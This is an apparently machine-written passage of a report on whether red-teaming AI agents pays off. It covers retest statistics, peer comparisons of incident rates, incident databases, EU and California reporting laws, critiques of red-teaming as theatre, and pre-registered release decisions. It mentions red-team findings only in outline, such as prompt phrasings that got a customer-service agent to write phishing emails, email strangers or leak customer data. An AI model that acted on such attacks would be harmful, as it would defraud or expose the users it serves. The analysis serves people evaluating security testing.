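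Narrowing the agent's access is often more reliable. If the agent can send transcripts only to an address the firm has already verified, an attacker cannot use it to email a stranger, whatever the attacker types. Code outside the model enforces this limit, so the firm can test it like any other software. But customers who want a transcript sent elsewhere lose a useful feature, and too many such limits would leave an agent that isn't worth running.

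These remedies also take different amounts of time. Switching off a tool may take minutes, a new filter days, and retraining weeks. If a firm disables email on the first day and restores it with a better filter on the thirtieth, a mean time to fix of one day fairly describes how long customers were exposed, but not how long the repair took. The firm should record both dates and anything customers had to do without in between.

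### Retesting with new attacks

A retest that repeats only the original attacks will make most repairs look successful. Suppose testers found 50 phrasings that got the agent to write phishing emails, and none of them works after the repair. The testers then write 50 new phrasings, and 12 succeed. That 24% success rate is a much better guide to what an attacker could do than the zero on the old phrasings.

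Even if every new attack fails, some doubt remains. After 50 fresh, independent attempts that all fail, the firm can be 95% confident only that the success rate for attacks of that kind is below about 6%. Showing that it is below 1% at the same confidence would take 299 failures in a row. A 1% chance of success would do little to deter attackers who can make thousands of attempts.

A flaw can look fixed by chance because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If a prompt triggers the flaw one time in 20, a single retest has a 95% chance of missing it, and 20 retests would still miss it 36% of the time. Testers should therefore decide before retesting how many attempts to make.

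The firm also has to check what else the repair changed. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless customer messages would block 100 a day if the agent received 10,000. Retraining can also bring back a flaw that engineers had already fixed, so testers need to retry old findings, including closed ones, on each new version of the model.

### Quick repairs and other people's work

If a firm rewards fast fixes, engineers have a reason to do the easy repairs first. Suppose they fix 90 trivial flaws in two days each and ten dangerous ones in 60 days each. The mean time to fix is under eight days, although attackers have about two months to exploit each dangerous flaw. Reporting each severity class separately helps, but it gives engineers a reason to argue for a lower rating and a longer deadline.

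curl handled Anthropic's 45 reports remarkably fast. Within two weeks its developers had dealt with all but 11 of the 41 real problems, as *curl on OSS-Scanner* records. Yet all five of the confirmed vulnerabilities were of low severity, and users had never run into most of the bugs. Anthropic had suggested patches for several of them, but the developers usually had to analyse the problem and write the repair themselves. In his newsletter that month, Stenberg described the difficulty of finding time to develop curl at all amid so many reports. A manager looking only at the speed of repair would see an excellent fortnight.

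Measuring speed also rewards shallow repairs. An engineer can block one phrasing or one malicious file and close the report the same day. *PatchBench* includes similar patches, which stopped the original attack but broke something else. If the flaw comes back under another description, the firm may count it as a new finding and its repair as a second quick fix. Having someone other than the engineer retest the repair makes this harder, but it adds to the cost of testing.

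A red team doesn't control which flaws product engineers fix or when customers install the fixes. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, notes that no law requires open-source projects to fix flaws, although curl does so for the sake of its users, its reputation and its paying support customers. A firm that cuts its red team's budget because repairs are slow may be penalizing the team for delays it didn't cause.

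The red team can still make repairs easier by removing duplicates, rating severity sensibly and giving engineers an attack they can reproduce. The firm can judge the red team on that work and hold the product's owners responsible for the time to fix. Neither group's figures will show whether a fix prevents an attack or whether the testers looked in the right places, and the average time to fix will be very short if the red team reports only trivial flaws.

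## The case for comparing incident rates with peers

A firm's red team can find flaws cheaply and need more time each year to break its agent, and its engineers can finish every repair within two weeks, while attackers do as much damage as before. Only a count of incidents, or of the losses they cause, can rule that out. Scott (2025) makes this argument about US cybersecurity policy in *Counting the Costs*. He wants governments to track the harm that incidents do, rather than internal attributes of systems such as the number of vulnerabilities found. In 2024 the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates that policy, told government auditors that the field had no outcome measures of this kind.

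One firm's record contains too few incidents to learn from, so the firm needs to compare itself with others. Scott quotes a question that the security expert Dan Geer imagined a firm's security chief facing, "How do I compare to my peers?" A firm that tests can't observe how the same year would have gone without testing, but it can look at similar firms that don't test. Suppose 1,000 firms much like the customer-service firm have no red team, and 100 of them have a serious incident in a year. Another 1,000 do test, and 60 of them have one. The 10% and 6% in the running example would then be measurements, and the firm would need to estimate only the cost of an incident. The comparison would also cover every step from test to prevented attack, including the one that no measure of the testing work covers.

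All of this depends on the two groups being similar, and firms that test usually differ from firms that don't.

### Why firms that test can have more incidents

Firms that expect attacks have more reason to test. Suppose there are 2,000 firms, and half are attractive targets. Without testing, each attractive target has a 20% yearly chance of an incident, and each of the others has a 4% chance. Testing cuts each firm's risk by 40%, but 80% of the attractive targets test and only 20% of the others do.

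| | Incident rate with testing | Incident rate without testing |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive targets | 12% (800 firms) | 20% (200 firms) |
| Other firms | 2.4% (200 firms) | 4% (800 firms) |
| All firms | 10.1% | 7.2% |

Testing helps both kinds of firm, yet the firms that test have more incidents overall. A reader who saw only the bottom row would conclude that testing does harm.

Firms also buy testing because they have had incidents. Suppose this time that testing has no effect. Of 1,000 firms, 100 have an incident, and half of those firms then hire a red team, compared with a tenth of the rest. A survey taken afterwards would find that 36% of the firms with a red team had experienced an incident, against 6% of those without one. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, describes studies of US hospitals that show how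 much the order of events matters. One found more breaches at hospitals that invested more in security. Another separated investments made before a breach from those made after, and found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to have a breach later.

Better monitoring also distorts the comparison. Suppose firms that red-team have a 6% chance of an incident and notice every one, while firms that don't red-team have a 10% chance and notice half. The firms that red-team will report the higher rate, 6% against 5%. Many red-team exercises check whether defenders notice the intrusion, which can improve detection, so a good programme may raise the number of recorded incidents in its first year.

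### Threat, exposure and security

Woods and Böhme (2021) set out a causal model for separating the effects of threat, exposure and security on harm. As von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg (2022) explain it, threat (the attackers and what they do) is the only condition necessary for harm. Security reduces the effect of threat, while exposure amplifies it. A firm with more ways in, or more worth taking, is more exposed and suffers more harm from the same attackers.

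Nobody can observe threat, exposure or security directly, so researchers use indicators, preferably several for each. For the customer-service agent, hostile messages per month could indicate threat, and the number of customers and the tools the agent can use could indicate exposure. Red-teaming would be one of many indicators of security. A fair comparison would be between firms with the same threat and exposure but different amounts of red-teaming.

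According to Woods and Böhme, simple statistics spuriously show that firms that spend more on security, or apply updates, are compromised more often. Once researchers account for threat and exposure, security explains an important part of the differences between firms. But exposure can still explain much more than security does. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of field studies, cites research on web-hosting companies in which the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

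Data for the model are hard to get. Von Skarczinski and colleagues applied it to a survey of 5,000 German firms but had no direct measure of threat, so they had to assume that a firm's other characteristics reflected the threat it faced. Their main analysis also used only 493 firms, all of which had suffered an incident and could put a cost on it. This sample can show what makes incidents more expensive, but it contains no firm whose security kept an incident from happening.

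### Israeli firms and an instrumental variable

Gandal and colleagues tried to solve the problem of timing with an official survey of Israeli businesses. In 2020 and 2021, the Central Bureau of Statistics sent it to 2,500 firms with more than ten employees. Because firms had to respond, 81% did. The researchers analysed the 993 firms that knew of the government's cybersecurity directives. Firms reported which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had handled a cyberattack in the previous 12 months. The average firm took 15 precautions, and 46% had handled an attack.

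Six of the precautions were basic and fairly easy to adopt: a strong password policy, timely software updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. About 37% of the firms had all six.

In the raw data, more precautions were associated with a higher chance of an incident, the opposite of the expected direction. Even after the researchers allowed for size, industry and internet use, each additional precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident, and having all six basic precautions with a 9.5-point higher chance.

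They then used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many precautions a firm takes but has no other connection with whether it suffers an incident. If incidents also vary with the instrument, the precautions must be the reason. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the government's directives, so they could use only firms that knew of the directives. The government issued these in June 2017, and the incidents in the survey happened in 2019 or later, so most firms would have acted before the incidents rather than in response to them. Of the 993 firms, 384 reported full implementation.

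The estimate for the six basic precautions can be reconstructed in three steps:

1. Other things being equal, firms that fully implemented the directives were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six precautions.
2. The published estimates imply that these firms were also about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident.
3. If the precautions are the only reason for the second difference, then moving a firm from incomplete to complete adoption lowers its chance of an incident by 5.8/15.4, or about 38 points.

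The riskiest firms were large, had high revenue, and used e-commerce and cloud services. Their estimated chance of an incident fell from 80% to 42%. When all 20 precautions were counted instead, going from 13 to 18 lowered the estimate from 81% to 58%.

### How far to trust the 38 points

The estimate is imprecise, with a two-sided p-value of 0.09 and a 95% interval from a fall of 81 points to a rise of five. Gandal and colleagues also report a one-sided test, which passes the usual 5% threshold but can detect only a reduction in incidents. Readers who think better-protected firms may notice more attacks have reason to prefer the two-sided result.

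The 38-point reduction also can't hold for every firm. The model subtracts the same amount from every firm's chance of an incident. It estimates that a small firm with none of the risky characteristics has a 26% chance without the precautions, so its chance with them would be minus 12%.

An earlier draft shows how much the size of the effect depends on the researchers' choices. That draft, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises* (Gandal, Riordan and colleagues, 2022), reported a fall from 69% to 21% for four precautions. Three of these are also among the later six, and the fourth was keeping several backups. The draft used a different statistical model, and its figures are for a different type of firm, one with many employees and high revenue but little internet presence, so the two results do not show that four precautions work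 better than six. The results agree on the direction of the effect, but they come from the same 993 firms, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation of the directives as a sign of vigilance, and their instrument relies on the assumption that vigilance reduces incidents only through precautions. They argue that this holds, but no test can fully confirm it. A vigilant firm may also train its staff better or answer alarms faster. When the analysis counts only the six basic precautions, vigilance can also reduce incidents through the other 14, because firms that implemented the directives had more precautions overall. The published figures suggest that this matters. Firms with all six basic precautions had 18 precautions on average and the rest had 13, so the 38-point and 23-point falls describe roughly the same difference between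 firms.

These problems would make precautions look more effective than they are, but others make them look less effective. Some firms may have implemented the directives because they had just been attacked, and the researchers calculate that this would bias their estimate towards zero. They therefore consider the estimate conservative, but this is true only if vigilance has no other effect.

The definition of an incident also makes a return hard to calculate, because the survey counted any attempted or successful breach that the firm had to handle. Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm, roughly 46 firms out of 993, which was too few for the researchers to analyse. A fall from 80% to 42% in attacks handled could mean that losses fell similarly, or that software now blocks many minor attacks before anyone has to deal with them.

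The study does not isolate red-teaming either. Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual precautions, so a red team that cited their result to justify its budget would be taking credit for the effects of other precautions, such as passwords and software updates. The study does provide evidence that some kind of security work can reduce incidents, and it shows that the raw comparison can have the wrong sign.

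### Field studies and insurers' claims

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviewed 18 studies of real organisations facing real attackers, seven from academics and 11 from industry. It ranks reducing the number of ways into a network as the most effective measure, followed by patching quickly. It does not rank red-teaming. The review supports part of the case for red-teaming, because testers can show a firm which entry points to close and which patches are urgent. But a firm may be able to learn both from a cheaper automated scan.

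How well a firm carries out a security measure seems to matter more than whether the firm has adopted it. In a Microsoft study, multi-factor authentication cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared 11 measures across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer claims. A survey that records only whether firms have a red team could easily miss a difference between good and bad testing.

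None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and well-run firms tend to do many things well. Organisations with multi-factor authentication paid ransoms in 69% of cases, compared with 81% of those without it, although multi-factor authentication does nothing to restore locked files. The review suggests that general competence explains both the use of authentication and the lower payment rate. In a comparison of red-teaming, such competence would make the firms that test look better, while their attractiveness to attackers would make them look worse. Without good measures of both factors, it is impossible to tell which error is larger.

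Insurers have the best outcome data. A claim means that a firm lost money, and an insurer or broker can link thousands of claims to its records of each customer's security. Coalition found that policyholders with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to claim, which is close to what a red team would want to know about whether repairs reduce losses. At-Bay reported claim rates of 0.19% for firms running Microsoft email on their own servers, 0.14% for those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for those using Google's. If these are annual rates, reliably detecting the difference between the two cloud services would take about 34,000 firms in each group, and few organisations other than insurers could assemble that many.

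Claims data leave out uninsured firms, losses that a policy does not cover, and incidents that insurers resolve without a formal claim. Industry reports often omit their methods. To study red-teaming, an insurer would have to record what testing each customer bought, when, and who did it.

### How many firms a comparison needs

Suppose researchers could find two groups of firms that differ only in whether they test. They want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly incident rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. The number of firm-years they need in each group is:

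*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. For the running example's fall from 10% to 6%, *n* is about 720. Smaller effects and rarer incidents need far more:

| Rate without testing | Rate with testing | Firm-years in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 720 |
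| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 5% | 3% | 1,500 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 7,800 |

The third row also applies to the running example if every firm notices only half of its incidents. The researchers then need twice as many firms, even though detection is equally poor in both groups.

Enough businesses use AI agents for such a study, but too few developers build the most advanced models. If there were ten such developers and only five red-teamed their models, the comparison would take 144 years. The leading developers already red-team their models, so researchers could at best compare those that test more with those that test less.

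The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, but a single attack can hit hundreds of firms that use the same component, as the Israeli researchers noted in their draft. Firms whose customer-service agents are built on one company's model would be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, so 720 of them might provide little more evidence than a few dozen unrelated firms.

### What AI incident databases count

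Three public databases record harm from AI: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined them and, after removing duplicates, counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The companies that provided or used the systems had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. The databases depend mainly on news coverage, so a firm can have a clean record because journalists did not cover its failures.

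*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which describes how to build an incident index for insurers, explains that public attention distorts incident counts. The AI Incident Database records more incidents when AI is in the news, and may record fewer as AI becomes routine. Companies' own disclosures have a different bias, because their counts can rise when they invest in detection.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count combines: how readily people report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. Their main example is US users who seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, the OECD's database contained one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. From OpenAI's published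 figures and usage data, they estimate that such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations that went wrong therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while the number of recorded cases tripled.

These estimates are rough, partly because they apply OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. Allowing for that uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put a 59% weight on the conclusion that use rose while harm per conversation fell. They could reach no conclusion about cyberattacks or deepfake scams, the kinds of harm that red-teaming is most often meant to prevent, because attackers do not identify themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

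Even a complete list of incidents would not be enough for a peer comparison. Researchers would also need to know which firms had no incidents, how much each firm used AI and how much testing it did. They would also have to decide whom to attribute each incident to. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AI Incident Database listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers of that system, whereas Allmendinger and colleagues count only the organisation that provided or used the system.

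Company filings do not fill the gap. US-listed companies must tell investors about material risks, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that for half of the 1,901 incidents they could match to filings, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its disclosure to refer to the incident.

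### What reporting laws add

By late 2026 several laws required some AI companies to report incidents, mostly to governments rather than to the public. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report them to the EU's AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody is required to combine or publish these reports.

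California's SB 53 covers only a handful of frontier developers and a narrow set of events, such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. It does not require public disclosure of incident reports. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to have enacted one.

These laws could still produce better evidence than news reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence for later policy, and urges California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A regulator with confidential reports could ask each developer what testing preceded an incident and whether that testing had found the flaw. The answers would help explain individual failures, but too few companies have to report, and the incidents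 are too rare, for a reliable comparison of incident rates.

### Claims of a set percentage fewer incidents

Security vendors often offer the figure a buyer wants. Arctic Wolf, for example, writes that detection and response practices can bring a 90% overall reduction when a firm implements them effectively. The company bases its advice on incidents it was called in to resolve. Its responders can judge what might have stopped each attack, but their cases do not include firms that followed the same practices and were never attacked, or firms that ignored the advice and came to no harm.

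The condition about effective implementation also makes such a claim hard to disprove. If a customer adopts the practices and still has an incident, the vendor can reply that the customer did not implement them effectively.

A buyer should ask what base the vendor calculated the percentage from, which firms it compared, over what period, and whether it counted attempts as incidents. Microsoft's 99% figure for multi-factor authentication at least comes from a published study, but even that figure applies to accounts rather than firms. A percentage that can't be traced to a comparison group should not go into the return formula. In the running example, a claimed 90% reduction would raise the benefit from $320,000 to $720,000 and the return from 28% to 188%.

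### The year-2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 these programs would treat the new year as 1900 and fail. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the flaw. The United States and Britain prepared heavily and countries such as Italy and Russia did much less, but few serious failures occurred anywhere.

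Much of the money may have been wasted. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that organisations that had done little suffered no great harm, and that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke. On this view, the low spenders show what would have happened to the others without the extra spending, and the benefit of that spending was small.

The low spenders may instead have been a poor comparison group. Many of them relied less on old, interconnected computer systems, so they had less to repair. Software companies also sold or sent them corrections already made for American and British customers. Countries that started late could copy methods that others had paid to develop.

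Both readings can be partly right. The evidence counts more strongly against the last and least urgent repairs than against the whole effort, since nobody observed what would have happened if the large software companies had done nothing. Peer comparison did not settle the matter, even though this case suited it unusually well in one respect, because no attacker preferred some targets to others and every system faced the same date.

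Red-teaming has the same kind of spillover. When one firm's testers find a flaw in a shared AI model and the developer fixes it, every other customer becomes safer. A comparison could then show equal incident rates for firms that test and firms that don't, even though testing had protected both. The opposite error arises if attackers who fail at one firm move to another. Suppose two equal-sized groups of firms both start with an incident rate of 10%. Testing lowers the rate to 6% in one group, and the diverted attacks raise it to 14% in the other. The comparison would show an eight-point benefit, although the total number of incidents had not changed.

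### Randomising who tests first

A staggered rollout, in which some firms start testing earlier than others, would improve on a one-time comparison of incident rates. Suppose the rate falls from 12% to 8% among firms that start this year and rises from 7% to 8% among firms that will start next year. Both groups have the same rate this year, but the early group improved by five points relative to the later one. Comparing the changes removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one being more attractive to attackers. This method does not help if the early firms started because they had just had an unusually bad year, since their rate would probably have fallen anyway.

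Choosing by lottery which firms are tested first solves that problem. An insurer could offer free red-teaming to 1,440 customers that use AI agents, with a randomly chosen half getting it in the first year and the rest in the second. Before the draw, the insurer would install the same monitoring at every firm and define what counts as a serious incident. Assessors who did not know which group a firm was in would decide which incidents met the definition and how much each one cost. Every firm would be offered testing within two years, which should make the trial easier to accept.

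The insurer should compare all the firms that won the lottery with all those that lost, including firms that ignored the result. Dropping the firms that declined testing would mean comparing keen firms with reluctant ones again. But if only 70% of the winners test and 10% of the losers buy testing elsewhere, the expected difference shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, and the insurer needs about 2,100 firms in each group. It could also use the lottery as an instrumental variable to estimate the effect on firms that tested because they won. The lottery is a much better instrument than the Israeli directives because its result cannot depend on how vigilant a firm already was.

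Firms that share an AI model or an important piece of software would ideally enter the lottery as a block, so that repairs prompted by one group do not also protect the other. This leaves fewer independent units, so the trial would have to be even larger.

Testing 720 firms at $250,000 each would cost $180 million, less whatever those firms would have spent on testing anyway. No single firm would pay for that, because in the earlier calculation, perfect knowledge of what its testing achieves was worth at most $49,000 a year to the firm. But that knowledge would be worth up to $196 million a year to 4,000 such firms together, so an insurer, an industry body or a government might reasonably fund a trial. Gandal and colleagues also call for field experiments.

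A cheaper version would send an independent team to attack every firm at the end of the first year. If the team broke into 50% of the untested firms and 30% of the tested ones, about 93 firms in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Success by hired attackers is only a proxy for success by real ones, but the comparison would at least show whether red-teaming makes firms harder to break into.

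A frontier developer could run a similar trial among its business customers by randomizing the order in which its red team tests their agents. With several thousand customers, it could measure the effect on common incidents such as fraud or leaked data. It would have to fix any dangerous flaw for all customers immediately, which would narrow the difference between those already tested and those still waiting. The developer would also learn almost nothing about disasters too rare to occur in either group.

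## The case against asking for a return figure

Most firms have to set next year's red-teaming budget without a randomised trial to guide them. Some critics and some defenders of red-teaming conclude that nobody should ask for a return figure. The critics suspect that red-teaming, as companies practise it, reassures people more than it protects them, and that a return figure would only add to the reassurance. The defenders think the testing is worth doing but would judge it as information for a decision, as practice for the people who defend a system, or as a duty.

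### Security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and detailed version of the criticism. It studied six exercises on models that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Testers found risky behaviour every time, but no exercise led to a decision not to release the model. Developers proposed or made changes, but often described them too vaguely for outsiders to judge whether the changes had dealt with the problem. None of the public accounts gave the full cost. Feffer and colleagues allow that companies may privately use red-teaming well, but write that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

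They also explain why a test might change so little. A company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while outside testers who would recommend it usually have no power to enforce it. Crowd workers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to stay with subjects that quickly produced harmful answers, so harder subjects could go untested. Of 104 research papers in the same survey, 69 dealt only with output whose harmfulness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaks of private data. A finding of disputed harm gives a company no clear reason to delay a release.

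In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and repairing the model and then releasing it may have been the right response. But unless a company has said beforehand which findings would stop a release, outsiders can't tell whether it released the model because the repair was good enough or because it had already decided to.

Later work has repeated the complaint. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that the view of red-teaming as theatre fits a wider pattern, in which AI companies acknowledge public concern and then point to measures already under way. Chouldechova and colleagues observed in 2026 that red-teaming keeps growing even though researchers have not fully addressed its known limits. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that some scepticism is healthy and respond with case studies from Microsoft's products.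 Those cases are good evidence that a red team can find real failures, which Feffer and colleagues never disputed.

Outside testing has become a mark of good practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, citing the company's broad set of evaluations and its work with external testers. This partly answers the objection about companies testing themselves, but it doesn't show that the results change what a company does.

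*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's account of four biology tests on its o3 model. The model did well on one test and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed the model just below the company's high-risk threshold, without explaining how it reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it. These tests measured capability rather than attacking safeguards, but a red-team report with the same omissions would be just as hard to interpret.

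### What a test is worth to a decision

Decision theorists value a test by the better choices it makes possible. Suppose a firm is about to release a product that will earn $5 million if it is sound and lose $20 million if it has a serious flaw. The chance of a flaw is 15%. A red team would catch 70% of such flaws and raise no false alarms.

1. If the firm releases the product untested, it can expect 0.85 × $5 million − 0.15 × $20 million, or $1.25 million. Holding the product back earns nothing, so the firm releases it.
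2. If the firm tests first, there is a 10.5% chance (0.15 × 0.70) that the testers find a flaw. The firm then cancels the release and earns nothing.
3. There is a 4.5% chance that the product has a flaw and the testers miss it. The firm releases the product and loses $20 million.
4. There is an 85% chance that the product is sound and earns $5 million.
5. With the test, the firm can therefore expect 0.85 × $5 million − 0.045 × $20 million, or $3.35 million.

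The difference, $2.1 million, is the most the firm should pay for the test. If the firm would release the product unchanged whatever the testers found, it can expect $1.25 million with or without the test, so the test is worth nothing to this decision, however skilled the testers are.

| Change to the example | Worth of the test |
|---|---|
| None | $2.1 million |
| The firm ignores half of the bad results | $1.05 million |
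| One sound product in ten fails the test | $1.675 million |
| The firm can repair a flaw for $1 million and then release | $2.52 million |
| The chance of a flaw is 1% | $140,000 |
| The chance of a flaw is 30% | $1.7 million |
| The firm releases regardless and fixes nothing | $0 |

A red team's value depends as much on whether the firm acts on its warnings as on how many flaws it catches. A team that catches 90% of flaws is worth $900,000 if the firm acts on only a third of its warnings, which is less than the $1.2 million a team is worth if it catches 40% and the firm acts on every warning.

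When the chance of a flaw is 30%, releasing the product untested would lose the firm $2.5 million on average, so the firm would shelve it. A clean test lets the firm release the product, and no count of avoided incidents would include that benefit.

A test can also leave a firm worse off. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw is still about 5% (0.045 ÷ 0.895). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean that the risks are low, particularly when the team had little access or few resources. If the firm treats a clean result as proof that there is no flaw and drops its other safeguards, a missed flaw could cost more than $20 million. If that cost exceeds about $67 million, the firm would have done better not to test.

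In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) call red-teaming "merely a performative exercise" when a company has no process for turning findings into improvements. But they also say that a company need not fix every risk to benefit greatly from knowing how its product could fail. That is right if the knowledge changes something else, such as the monitoring, the insurance or the plan for switching the product off. They would also start red-teaming much earlier, by asking whether the product needs AI at all. A red team can still change almost every decision about the product if it starts before anyone has written code, but very few if it starts a week before launch.

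The value of information is still a sum of money, and calculating it requires estimates of the chance of a flaw, the detection rate and the loss. People who want to avoid a return figure therefore can't use the $2.1 million without relying on the same guesses. They can use the last row of the table, because a firm doesn't need to estimate anything to find out whether any result would change its plans.

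### Decisions recorded before the test

The practical measure is a record, written before the test, of what each result would change. For the customer-service agent, it might look like this:

| Result | What the firm will do |
|---|---|
| Testers get the agent to email a stranger | Switch off email until a retest with new attacks fails |
| Testers obtain another customer's data | Postpone the release |
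| Testers get the agent to insult a customer | Release, and repair within 90 days |
| Testers achieve none of these in 200 hours | Release with email switched on |
| Testers find something not on this list | The head of product decides within five days, and writes down why |

The firm should also record what it would do if it ran no test. This written plan supplies a small part of the missing counterfactual. If the plan was to release with email switched on, and the firm switched email off after the test, the record shows that the test changed a decision, without relying on managers' memories of what they intended. If the entry in every row of the record is "release", the firm can skip the test and save the money, or state its other reason for testing.

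Feffer and colleagues propose similar questions. They would have a company set the acceptable level of risk and the criteria for success before the test, and specify afterwards who must make the repairs and how to check that they work.

Something close to this now applies to the most capable models in Europe. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for their developers to comply with the AI Act. In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test these models. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must add a safety margin for flaws that the tests may have missed. If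 the risk is unacceptable, they may not go ahead until they have reduced it and assessed it again. They must also report why they went ahead and under what conditions their reasons would no longer hold.

On paper, this is a substantial answer to the 2024 complaint. But developers choose their own thresholds, and a company that wants to release a model can set one that no likely result would cross. It can also revise the thresholds later, although it must log what it changed and why. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, which has to protect trade secrets, so outsiders may still be unable to check whether a result changed a release.

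Counting changed decisions would be a poor substitute for reading the record. In the release example, a firm that always obeys its testers stops about one release in ten, and has a 51% chance of stopping none of six releases. The tests that did not stop a release were still worth buying, because the firm could not have known beforehand which tests would find a flaw. A target for changed decisions would also encourage red teams to exaggerate their findings and managers to propose features they expected to withdraw.

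### Practice for the defenders

A red team can be useful even if the firm already knows about every flaw it exploits, because the exercise gives defenders practice at noticing and stopping an intruder. Adobe judges its security red team mainly on this. It rejects counts of operations and of vulnerabilities, partly because other teams in many companies already look for bugs, and measures three periods instead:

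- Time to detection runs from an action that should trigger an alert until the alert reaches the people who respond to incidents.
- Time to containment runs from the alert until the defenders cut off the intruders' remote control, so that they can do nothing more.
- Time to eviction ends when the defenders have removed every foothold that would let the intruders return.

Adobe gives two starting points for the last of these, the first alert and the moment the intruders install their first foothold. The two can be days apart, so a firm that copies the measure has to choose one.

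Harder attacks take longer to notice, so Adobe also scores each stage of an attack from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Breaking in through a well-known flaw might score 1, and using a complex, unreported flaw might score 5. Suppose defenders took four hours to detect level 2 attacks last year and six hours to detect level 4 attacks this year. The defenders may well have improved even though detection took longer. The scores show why the two times are hard to compare, but not how much longer detection should take at each level. To show improvement, the firm needs attacks of the same difficulty in both years.

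When an attack goes unnoticed, Adobe treats it as a gap and works with its engineers to add or change detection rules. A firm could record this kind of changed decision in advance.

These measures show whether defenders are getting better, which a count of bugs can't. Turning them into avoided losses is harder. If an intruder needs 20 hours to copy a customer database, cutting the total time to detection and containment from 200 hours to 30 would not save the database, but cutting it from 30 to 12 would. The value of an exercise therefore depends on how fast real intruders work. Adobe has not published its own times, so outsiders can't tell how much its defenders have improved. Its red team also both designs the attacks and measures the response, so if the team gradually overrated the difficulty of its attacks, the defenders would appear to improve.

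The customer-service firm could run the same kind of exercise. Its testers would take control of the agent and record how long staff took to notice and to switch off its email. Outsiders misused Meta's Instagram support tool for about six weeks before the company noticed, so faster detection would have been very valuable even if no tester had found the flaw.

### Testing as a legal duty

The law requires a few companies to test their models. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, developers of such models must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about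 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The customer-service firm would not normally be one of them, because it builds its agent on another company's model.

The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and require a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model, even if the model has harmed nobody. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*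 explains that the Commission regards technical discussions with developers as its first tool and may use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

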